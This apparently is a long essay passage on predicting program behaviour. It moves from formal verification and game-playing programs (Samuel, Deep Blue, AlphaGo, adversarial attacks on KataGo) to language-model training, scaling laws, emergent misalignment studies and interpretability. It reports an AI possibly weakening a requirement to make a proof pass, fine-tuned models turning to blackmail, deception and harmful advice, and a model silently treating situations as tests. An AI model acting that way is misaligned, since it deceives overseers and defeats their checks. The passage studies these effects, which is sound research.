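Most of the work on seL4 went into writing proofs, and AI systems can now do some of that work. In September 2025 Bursuc and colleagues published *A benchmark for vericoding*, a collection of tasks in which a model is given a formal requirement and must write a program and a proof that the program meets it. The models they tried solved 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in much of the proof automatically. They solved 44 per cent in a system for the language Rust and 27 per cent in Lean, where the writer has to supply more of the proof. The tasks were far smaller than a kernel, and models have improved since. In February 2026 Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described an experiment in which Anthropic's model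 Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original.

An AI's mistakes matter less in writing proofs than in ordinary programming, because the checker rejects any proof with a false step. If models could write and update proofs on the scale of seL4's, computing costs might replace the 11 person-years of work in the table, and verifying each change would cost less too. The economic argument for leaving software unproved would then be much weaker.

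But checking a program against a requirement does not show whether the requirement is the right one. For example, a compression program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy the requirement that decompression gives back the original. Somebody has to notice that the requirement does not include making files smaller. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring verification into the mainstream, and he expected the difficulty to move to defining the requirement correctly.

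The seL4 project suggests that getting the requirement and the design right is hard even for experts. While proving that the detailed design met the requirement, the team made about 300 changes to the requirement and 200 to the design, and about half of these changes concerned real bugs. Each time a proof failed, people had to decide whether the requirement or the design was wrong. An AI system told only to make the proof succeed could weaken the requirement, and the result would still pass the checker. Someone therefore has to review every change to the requirement, although that is much less work than writing the proof.

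Experts can write down what a kernel must do. Nobody has done this for a program that recognises cats. People can judge whether an image shows a cat, but they cannot state exactly which arrangements of pixels count as one.

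## Game-playing programs that beat the people who wrote them

A program that plays a board game must win without breaking the rules. This requirement can be stated in a few words, unlike the requirement for a program that recognises cats. After each game its makers can check whether the program met it, even if they could never have found the moves themselves. Games are therefore a good test of how much people can know about a program that is better than they are at its task.

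In 1952 Ross Ashby, the psychiatrist Turing had written to about learning, published a paper called *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* Ashby thought it could. The designer could use a physical source of chance, such as radioactive decay, to suggest ways of playing, and have the machine keep those that led to wins. Natural selection produces well-adapted animals in a similar way. The designer would have to know the rules and how to recognise a win, but would need no ideas about strategy.

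On this account, some of the machine's skill begins as noise that nobody put in on purpose, which seems to contradict the source claim. A defender of that claim can answer that the noise contains bad play as well as good, and that the designer supplied the test that separates them. Ashby would have agreed that the test matters, since he wrote in 1956 that problem solving is largely a matter of selection. But a designer can supply a test for winning without knowing which strategies will pass it.

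A machine can also outplay its designer without any randomness, by calculating further ahead. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) suggested that a chess machine "might well defeat the program designer". It added that a sufficiently annoyed designer could easily weaken the machine's play. A designer can therefore still control how well a program plays even if it beats them every time.

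### How Samuel's program chose a move

Arthur Samuel's checkers program was a practical test of Ashby's question. Samuel estimated that exploring every line of play in checkers would involve about 10^40 choices of move, which would take 10^21 centuries even at three choices every billionth of a second. His program ran on an IBM 704 and usually had about 30 seconds for each move, so it looked a few moves ahead and estimated how good the resulting positions were.

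The program normally looked at least three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. If a capture was pending, it looked further, up to 20 moves, because scoring a position in the middle of an exchange of pieces would be misleading. It then worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the machine. Suppose that move A allows two replies, leading to positions worth +50 and −20, while move B allows replies leading to +7 and +3. The program plays B, because the opponent's best reply to A leads to −20 and the best reply to B leads to +3.

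The scores came from a formula that added up several measurements of the board, each multiplied by a weight. One term compared the two sides' pieces, counting three points for a king and two for an ordinary piece. Samuel fixed this term himself because it set the program's goal. If he had reversed its sign, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, trying to lose its pieces, and would have got better at it with practice. He also deliberately calculated the term so that his program favoured exchanging pieces when it was ahead.

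### Two ways of learning

Samuel tried two methods of improving the program. The simpler was rote learning, in which the program saved positions from its games along with the scores it had found by looking ahead. For example, the program might save a position with a score based on looking three moves ahead. If it met that position in a later game at the end of another three-move search, the saved score in effect let it look six moves ahead. It could then save the new result and use it in a later search to reach nine.

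Samuel had to correct a flaw in this method. Two kings can nearly always beat one, so with that advantage, every move the program considered led to a position it had saved as a win. Nothing in the scoring favored a quick win, and the program could move its kings around forever without finishing the game. Samuel made it reduce a score slightly for each move it looked ahead, so that nearer wins scored higher. With about 53,000 saved positions, the program played very good openings but had improved little in the middle game, and Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice.

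The second method changed the scoring formula. Samuel supplied 38 possible terms in addition to the one for pieces. The program used 16 at a time and held the other 22 in reserve to replace terms that seemed to contribute little. It practised by playing against itself, as two players called Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights during the game, while Beta kept the same formula. If Alpha won, Beta took over its formula. If Alpha failed too often, usually three times, the program set the weight of Alpha's leading term to zero to push Alpha out of a dead end.

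Alpha did not have the true value of a position, so it compared two of its own estimates. At each turn it scored the board by looking ahead, then subtracted the score the formula had given the board on its previous turn. Samuel called the difference delta. A positive delta suggested that the earlier position had been better than the formula indicated, so the terms that had counted in its favour deserved more weight.

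For each term, the program kept a number c between −1 and 1 that recorded how often the term's sign had matched delta's. After a move it updated the number like this:

new c = c + (s − c) / N

Here s is 1 if the signs matched and −1 if they didn't. N starts at 16 and rises in stages to at most 256 as moves accumulate for the term, so each later move has less effect.

Suppose Alpha scored the board at +4 on its last turn and now gets +10 by looking ahead, without any change in the balance of pieces. Delta is +6. A term for mobility had contributed a positive amount to the earlier score, and a term for control of the centre had contributed a negative amount. Their c values were 0.40 and 0.20, and N is 16:

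- Mobility rises to 0.40 + (1 − 0.40)/16 = 0.4375.
- Control of the centre falls to 0.20 + (−1 − 0.20)/16 = 0.125.

To turn the c values into weights, the program divided the larger by the smaller, rounded down to a whole number n, and made the weight of the term with the larger c 2^n times the other. Before the move, the ratio was 0.40/0.20 = 2, so mobility's weight was four times as large. After that single move, the ratio was 0.4375/0.125 = 3.5, so n was 3 and mobility's weight was eight times as large. Samuel could deny that the machine originated anything because he wrote every rule in this calculation, but he did not choose how much weight mobility would get.

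Samuel also did not know beforehand which terms would matter. During the first 28 practice games, at least 20 different terms held the largest weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed. Alpha won 16 of these games and lost 12. Its learning was erratic, partly because bad play by an opponent caused the program to change weights that were not at fault. Samuel corrected this and other faults, and in the first 28 games of a second series Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. He warned against comparing the two results too closely, partly because a programming error had, without his realizing it, stopped Beta from taking over Alpha's formula for part of the second series.

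### Ten hours or twenty

According to Samuel, the program could learn to play better than its author in "8 or 10 hours of machine-playing time". Wiener, in the article that Samuel later answered, gave 10 to 20 playing hours. Samuel's figure is better evidence because he ran the experiments, though he mentions only amateur opponents and checkers masters in his account, and no match against himself.

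Samuel and Wiener may have been using different standards, since Samuel wrote of a better game than the author's and Wiener of "a marked superiority". Practice games averaged 68 moves, so at 30 seconds a move each would take 34 minutes. Ten hours would cover only about 17 games, and the first 28 would take about 16 hours. Amateurs who played the machine between games 15 and 21 called it "tricky but beatable", and by the end of the series it had become "a better-than-average player". Anyone who wanted a clear margin over the author would have had good reason to wait until then.

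Wiener reported that people who had played against these machines found them original in their tactics and even in how they weighted their strategy, though he noted that they were clumsy at finishing off a won game. Samuel had seen the same weakness in the program that adjusted its weights, which after 28 games still could not win with two kings against one in a corner of the board. Wiener concluded that such machines escape "from the completely effective control" of their makers. In one sense they do, because Samuel could not beat the program by playing well, but he could change its limits by hand or return it to an earlier state whenever its learning went wrong.

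In 1962 the program won a game against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut whom people have often described as one of the best in America at the time. Jonathan Schaeffer, who later led the team that built Chinook, a much stronger checkers program, doubted this. He found that Nealey did not win the Connecticut championship until 1966, and that he lost to the program through a mistake in a position he could have drawn. Nealey also won a return match in 1963. Samuel's 1967 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, describes an improved version as "still unable to outplay checker masters". The program had answered Ashby's question by beating its designer, who was a much weaker player than a master.

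### Deep Blue and move 37

Later programs beat everyone, including their designers. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. It examined about 200 million positions a second, and none of the engineers who built it could have given Kasparov a serious game. A surprising move can also come from a fault. Murray Campbell, one of the engineers, later told the writer Nate Silver that a puzzling rook move near the end of the first game was the result of a bug. The program had failed to choose a move and picked one at random. Kasparov's side reportedly took it as a sign of very deep calculation.

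Go was harder to program than chess. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. They capture groups of stones by surrounding them and try to control more of the board. According to Smartmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, a player has about 250 possible moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess. A chess program can roughly judge a position by counting pieces, but in Go all stones have the same value, so programs could not reliably tell who was ahead.

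DeepMind's AlphaGo used two neural networks to choose its moves. The first learned from 30 million positions in strong players' games to estimate where a person would play next. AlphaGo then played millions of games against itself, and the second network learned from these to estimate who would win from a given position. During a game, AlphaGo used the first network to select moves to explore, and the second, together with quick simulated games, to evaluate the resulting positions. It examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had.

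In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake (Google DeepMind, 2026). About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, writes that the engineers looked into the program and estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would have played the move. Lee thought for more than 12 minutes before replying, and lost the game.

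The 1 in 10,000 figure is an estimate, of the kind the first network makes, of the chance that a human player would choose the move, not the chance that AlphaGo would. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, reasons that the rest of the calculation must have rated the move very highly to overcome such a low starting estimate. Bailey also notes that AlphaGo's search used random sampling, so the same trained program might have chosen differently if run again. Those random choices are another example of unrecorded input.

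The engineers had AlphaGo's code and every number in its networks, and they could have run a second copy on the same position. But they had to look up the reason for move 37 after the program had played it. In a documentary that Dean quotes, one of them called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program". That may be true, but the program's simplicity gave them no way to foresee the move.

### Predicting the win without the moves

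The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge found that he could not write convincingly about characters far more intelligent than himself, because he would have had to work out what they would do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI, built on this to distinguish predicting a skilled player's moves from predicting the result. If Deep Blue's programmers could have predicted its moves at the board, they could have played those moves themselves and been as strong as the program. They could not predict its moves, but they could still expect it to win.

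Working out Deep Blue's moves by hand would have been far too slow, since one second of its search would take more than six years at one position a second. Running a copy of the program would be faster, but then the chess skill would come from the copy.

Chess ratings let people forecast a result without considering any moves. The Elo system gives each player a number based only on past results. If one player's number is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 10/11, or about 0.91.

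A forecast of this kind requires a reason to trust the program's skill, and unpredictable moves don't provide one. A program that picks legal moves at random is even harder to predict than AlphaGo, and it loses nearly every game. DeepMind's evidence before the Seoul match was good but limited. In October 2015 AlphaGo had won all five formal games against the European champion, Fan Hui, though he won two of five informal ones, and it had trained for five more months since then. Lee, who had studied those games, expected to beat it easily. AlphaGo won the match four games to one. It lost the fourth game after Lee played a move that AlphaGo had also estimated a human would choose only 1 time in 10,000.

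Proof is a stronger reason for trust than a record of wins. In 2007 Schaeffer's team finished a computer proof that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. The makers of a program that follows the proof know it can never lose, even though they may not know its next move against a particular opponent. Nobody has such a proof for Go on a full-sized board, so people's trust in Go programs depends on the programs' records.

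### A ring of stones

In 2022, David Wu's free program KataGo was the strongest Go program available to the public and far better than any human professional. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs solely to beat it. Each attacking program had to follow the ordinary rules and played against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own side of the games and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

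The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules KataGo used. These wins were arguably a technicality, since two human players would probably have agreed that most of the attacker's stones were dead. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a new attacker, which found a real weakness in KataGo's play.

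The website *Adversarial policies in Go* describes how the second attack works. The attacker builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not react until it is too late, and the attacker captures the whole ring. This strategy won more than 97 per cent of games when KataGo was searching deeply enough to beat any professional. It still won 72 per cent when KataGo examined ten million positions for each move.

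The attackers that beat KataGo were bad at Go. Amateurs could beat them, although KataGo would easily beat those amateurs. The Elo formula can't describe this, because it assumes that a single number measures each player's strength. A score of 97 per cent against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 600 points, which would rate an attacker far above the best players in the world, but its games against amateurs would rate it below those amateurs. KataGo had built its record against opponents who were trying to play well, so that record did not show how it would do against this strategy.

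Anyone could download KataGo's code and weights, but people found its weakness by playing against it and studying its replies. This is almost the reverse of Turing's Manchester program, which was predictable from its code but not from its replies. Wang and colleagues did not give the attacker access to KataGo's weights. Once they understood the trick, a human expert used it without a computer's help to beat several top Go programs consistently.

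### Attempts at a defence

Beginners learn to avoid the trap once someone explains it. From December 2022, KataGo's developer had the program begin a small share of its practice games from positions containing such rings, and the new versions defended well against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others by training new attackers.

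In the second defence, an attacker learned to beat KataGo, KataGo learned to beat the attacker, and so on for nine rounds. The third tested an explanation from KataGo's developer, who had suggested that the network might assess the safety of small groups correctly but fail on large rings because it builds up its evaluation of the board from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly, and estimated that it reached the level of top human players.

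| Defended program | Search per move (visits) | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo reaches a superhuman level at only 64 visits, where a visit is one step of the search. Every attacker in the table won by capturing a ring, though the rings differed in size and in what lay inside them. People hardly notice these differences, but a network that had learned to handle one kind of ring often failed on another. The vision transformer's result makes the developer's explanation unlikely. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, since a program that practises only against itself may never meet an opponent who plays like this. They have not shown this, so even the people who know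 these programs best are still not certain why they fail.

The defences helped. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker that won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version won only 27 per cent when KataGo searched 65,536 visits. Another attacker beat the nine-round program in 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, but in only 4 per cent at 4,096. Training a program to resist any fixed attack took little computing. In the nine-round contest, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, and Tseng and colleagues think faster ways to find attacks might eventually make a full defence possible. The newest network they tested dates from May 2024, so their results do not show how well later versions of KataGo would resist.

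KataGo is still extremely strong in ordinary games. In July 2026 it won the first game of a three-game match in Seoul against Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, who resigned after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*). PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reports that a human won a series, very possibly the same one. How much such a win counts against the program's skill depends on whether the player had a handicap and whether he used a known weakness.

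### What the rulebook supplies

Step 4 of the five-step inference, that makers know the outcome, is false for these programs' moves but partly true for their results. KataGo's developer could predict very reliably that it would beat a strong professional playing in the usual way. He could not have said in 2022 that it would beat every opponent, and in fact some opponents could beat it. A long list of wins covers only the kinds of opponent the program has played, which is the same difficulty Dijkstra saw in testing.

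Predicting even this much depends on the rules of the game. Dean points out that Go has deterministic rules and a single reward at the end, for winning or losing. Makers can therefore generate millions of practice games with the same rules as real ones and determine who won with a few lines of code. Samuel listed definite rules and a definite goal among his reasons for choosing checkers, and he added that many economically important problems have no such rules. A program that manages a hospital's beds may encounter situations that were not in its training, and people may disagree about whether it did well.

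A prediction that a program will win is also reassuring only if winning is what people want. In a game, players agree that winning is the goal. Wiener imagined using a war game to train a machine for nuclear war. He wrote that if the game's rules for victory did not match what a country really wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing the nation's survival. Its makers could correctly predict its high score and still be wrong to use the machine.

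The rules of the game also make unforeseen moves harmless. AlphaGo could only place a stone on an empty point or pass, so its makers knew every possible effect of its next move on the board, even when they couldn't predict the move. Even if a program that can send messages or spend money reaches the result its makers predicted, the steps it takes to get there can do damage.

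## Trained models, whose rules nobody wrote

AlphaGo's engineers wrote the program that trained its networks, but nobody wrote the millions of weights that the training produced. The same is true of language models such as those behind ChatGPT. Unlike AlphaGo, they have no game rules limiting what they can output, and there is often no simple test of whether an answer was good.

A model with a single weight shows how training works. Suppose it multiplies its input by a weight w, and its data consist of one example, in which the input 2 should give the output 6. After each attempt, the training program changes w in proportion to the error:

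new w = w + 0.2 × (6 − 2w)

If w starts at 1, it becomes 1.8, then 2.28, then about 2.57, and keeps approaching 3. The programmer wrote the rule and chose the example but never wrote the 3, although it is easy to predict in this case. Developers train a language model in much the same way on passages of text, where the correct output is the next token, a word or part of a word. Qwen3-235B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, has 235 billion weights. Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, which would take one person about 200,000 years to read without a break.

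### What the makers specified

The makers of a language model choose its structure, training rule, data and random starting weights. If they also record the order of the examples and the details of the arithmetic, these choices determine every weight. The finished model is fully specified too, because anyone with the file of its weights can look up any number in it and calculate the model's output for any input. Step 1 of the five-step inference therefore holds for both the training program and the model it produces.

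The source claim also holds, since everything the model does follows from rules and data that people supplied. But most of those people didn't know they were supplying training data. Someone who answered a question on an internet forum in 2009 wasn't trying to instruct a machine, and the developers who collected the answer have probably never read it.

Having the weights is also different from having ordinary code. Line 4 of the binary search is meant to find the middle of a list, so a reader can check whether it does. No programmer assigned a purpose to any of Qwen3's weights, so if the model gives bad medical advice, its makers can call this a bug but cannot point to a line where somebody made the mistake.

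A model's makers cannot always find the cause of its behaviour in the training data. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a much smaller set of examples, that adjusts how a finished model behaves. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied undesirable traits in a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and a tendency to resort to blackmail in a contrived test. Removing the examples that show a trait often works badly as a remedy. Another model, the "teacher", had written the answers in the examples. For some small sets of questions, using a different teacher's answers got rid of the date confusion and the blackmail, but leaving the questions out did not. Engels and Nanda still do not know which examples, or which characteristics of them, pass on the traits.

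Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained models to continue lists of random numbers between 0 and 999. They calculated how far learning each number would push a model towards naming a particular animal as its favourite, then excluded some of the numbers from the training. This changed which animal the model named. The most effective numbers to exclude differed between models, and even between training runs that began from different random weights. The result is preliminary, and Long and Paulo are unsure why the method works. Someone who read the whole data set would find nothing about animals, but a calculation that used the model itself could partly predict the effect.

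### Getting the same answer twice

People often call language models unpredictable because they give different answers to the same question. Most of this variation is deliberate. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token. After "The cat sat on the", it might give 60 per cent to "mat", 30 per cent to "sofa" and 10 per cent to "roof". The surrounding program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and runs the model again.

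A setting called the temperature controls how much chance matters. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. At a temperature of 0.5, it squares them, and the three chances become about 78, 20 and 2 per cent. At temperature 0, it always takes the most likely token. The random numbers used in sampling are another case of unrecorded input, since anyone who saves them can replay the answer exactly.

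At temperature 0 there are no random numbers to save, so the same question should always get the same answer. In practice it often did not, because of rounding. Suppose a computer rounds every number to three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones.

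*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes different answers to the same prompt to the way servers group requests. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and it may divide up its sums differently depending on the batch's size. An identical batch gives an identical result, but other people's requests are part of the input, and no user can see how many there are. The resulting differences are tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher, and everything after it may change too. Many people had instead blamed the processors, which carry out thousands of calculations at once and may finish them in a different order each time.

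Horace He and colleagues asked Qwen3-235B to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, with answers 1,000 tokens long. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were the same for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's birth date, 11 May 1918. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

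The fix makes the software slower. In a test on a smaller model, a batch of requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the best repeatable version. Exact repetition may also require the same equipment, since *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the processors can significantly change a model's answers.

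The repair made Qwen3's answers repeatable but no easier to predict before the first run. That run showed what the other 999 answers would be, but until then, anyone who wanted to know whether the answer would mention Queens had to run the model or guess. The same is true of the next question. Randomness does not always prevent prediction. A casino can predict a year's roulette takings fairly well without being able to predict a single spin, and a chatbot that samples its words will still nearly always name Paris as the capital of France.

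Makers can test their model in advance on any question they think of, because running a copy takes seconds. Its answers to other questions are much harder to predict, and for models of this size nobody can yet replace testing with proof.

### Average error and combined scores

Makers can predict some averages well, even before they train a model. A standard measure of error, called the loss, is low when a model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted this formula to the results:

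loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. With 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94, so the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14 per cent. With ten times as many weights and tokens, the loss falls to about 1.81 and the probability rises to about 16 per cent. Other researchers later found errors in the formula's constants, but its general form has held up.

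Formulas like this are called scaling laws. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) write in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* that scaling laws predict performance reliably, but that researchers had mostly studied them for one fixed mixture of text at a time. Their method converts the loss on one data set into a prediction for another. They report that its predictions remained good for models trained with 20 times as much computation as the models used to fit the curves.

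A small fall in the loss might come from better spelling, better arithmetic or a new ability to write working computer attacks, and the formula doesn't show which. *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task* (2024) described the question of whether scaling laws could predict performance on particular tasks as still "largely unanswered".

Combined test scores have also followed a fairly regular trend. The research group Epoch AI merges the results of many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch fitted a straight line to the record-setting models up to June 2026 and extended it. For 3 September, the line gave 165.3, with a 90 per cent chance that the next record would fall between 162.0 and 170.8. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra that day, and Epoch scored it at 167. This was within the predicted range,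 though the range covers more than seven months of progress.

The line would have been much less useful if drawn before September 2024, when the best score was rising by only about 6 points a year. The trend became steeper when reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The line for the older kind of model, extended to September 2026, would have reached about 145, or 22 points below Astra. Epoch AI looked for such a change in four measures of capability, including this one, and found it in some of the others too. A trend is a good guide while developers keep doing roughly the same thing, but it can't be used to predict a new method.

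Expert judgement has a mixed record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reviews predictions that 169 people made in 2022. Some were experts in the subjects concerned, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. On the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and the experts 8.6 per cent, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI did so in July 2025. In 2026 the institute wrote that recent test results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

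Forecasts over a shorter period have done better. Epoch AI found that a survey's median forecasts for 2025 were nearly right on two tests of research and mathematics and fairly close on two others. The exception was Cybench, a test of computer hacking, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. One likely reason is that some respondents went by how hard the test looked instead of extending the existing trend.

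These misses are weaker evidence against step 4 of the inference than they may seem, because the forecasters had no code to read. In 2022 nobody had yet built the systems that would compete in 2025. A more direct test is whether people can predict what a known model will do after a known course of training.

### Training on insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for programming help and receives code with an undisclosed security flaw. When asked about other subjects, the fine-tuned model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. On eight questions that the researchers had selected, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning that they expressed harmful aims or values. On a wider set of questions, the rate was about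 6 per cent. The original GPT-4o and a version fine-tuned on secure code gave almost no such answers.

To check whether others would have expected this, Betley and colleagues surveyed researchers before publishing. They showed them a long list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. This is better evidence than the team's own surprise, because people who already know a result easily persuade themselves that they saw it coming.

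Other teams have confirmed the effect. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, a replication from 2026, GPT-4o did worse on all six tests after training on insecure code, and deception rose by 23.1 percentage points. But the effect varies a great deal between models, and the same paper cites a study that found none in Qwen3-32B. Larger models were affected differently from smaller ones, and models that had behaved better before this training tended to worsen more. That correlation was −0.60, which would account for only about a third of the variation between models.

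In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed that training a model on bad advice has a similar effect to training it on bad code. After they trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme, among other things, to a user who needed money quickly. The effect seemed easy to reverse, since training on about 200 harmless examples returned the model trained on insecure code to normal on their tests.

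Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that the cure was incomplete. They gave models like these up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models then did well on the standard questions but could still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the insecure code, for example by asking for the answer as Python code.

Mixing good and bad examples from the start hid the problem in the same way. In one experiment, 20 per cent of the training data consisted of recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. When a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary conversation and asked for answers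 in the form of code:

| Model | Insecure code in the data | Misaligned answers to code-like prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 43.3% |

Without the code-like prompt, the rate never exceeded 0.4 per cent for GPT-4o or 2.1 per cent for GPT-4.1, even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code. With it, the overall rate rose steadily as the researchers added more insecure code, but on some questions the rate rose and then fell. For those questions, someone who knew exactly how the model was trained could not safely predict even whether more insecure code would make the answers worse.

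The original study also trained models on a version of the data in which the user asks for insecure code for educational purposes, and found no wider misalignment in them. Dubiński and colleagues found significant misalignment in GPT-4.1 after similar training when the test questions also mentioned an educational purpose. Betley, an author of both studies, knew the effect as well as anyone but had missed this case because the original test questions didn't mention an educational purpose.

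None of this proves that the behaviour was unpredictable. Anyone who suspected the effect could have found it by running the training and asking the model a few questions, which is how Betley and colleagues found it. Researchers now know to look for such effects, and the research organisation Transluce published work in November 2026 on predicting what fine-tuning will do. But the people who chose the training data did not know its effects just from having chosen it.

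### Predicting from the inside

Turing expected a machine's teacher to be ignorant of its inner workings. Interpretability research tries to reduce that ignorance by discovering how a trained model produces its outputs. Most of its methods examine activations, the numbers a model calculates while it handles an input. Unlike the weights, activations change from one input to the next.

The OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites the activations at one point in a model as a combination of a few "features" from a large collection. People try to work out what each feature represents from the texts that activate it most. From 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, the team picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training. They strengthened or weakened these one at a time and found ten that strongly affected misalignment. Strengthening one of them, called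 the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the badly trained models behave better.

This feature sometimes revealed that training was producing misalignment before the team's ordinary tests did, so it could serve as an early warning. But the team found it by studying models that had already gone wrong in a known way, and a different kind of bad behaviour might not involve the same feature. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used the activations that test questions produced before fine-tuning to predict how badly the model would answer them afterwards, though this still requires someone to know which questions to ask.

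Researchers can also find information in a model's activations that has no effect on what the model does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) warns that researchers have been tempted to assume a model uses any information they can recover this way. The OpenAI team had better evidence that the model used the feature, because changing the feature changed the answers.

A newer technique from Anthropic turns activations into ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without mentioning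 this in its answer. The training directly rewards accurate reconstruction but not true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods.

All these techniques require running the model first. Predicting a model's behavior from its weights alone would be closer to reading a program, as *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out, but it is much less advanced. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes methods that estimate a network's overall accuracy from statistics about its weights. Such an estimate can help someone choose between networks, but it does not show what a network will do with a particular input.

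The two best-known industrial teams have become less ambitious about understanding models completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues) that it had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to more practical problems. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully, but it now gives more attention to monitoring models and investigating unwanted behaviour, including attacks on real computer systems. It also still aims to anticipate how training will shape a model.

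One result from 2026 does predict something from the weights without running the network, namely its average output over random inputs. People normally estimate this average by trying many inputs. For a very small network, a formula can replace the trials. Suppose a single unit doubles its input and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. If the inputs follow the standard bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the average output is 2/√(2π), or about 0.798. An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.01.

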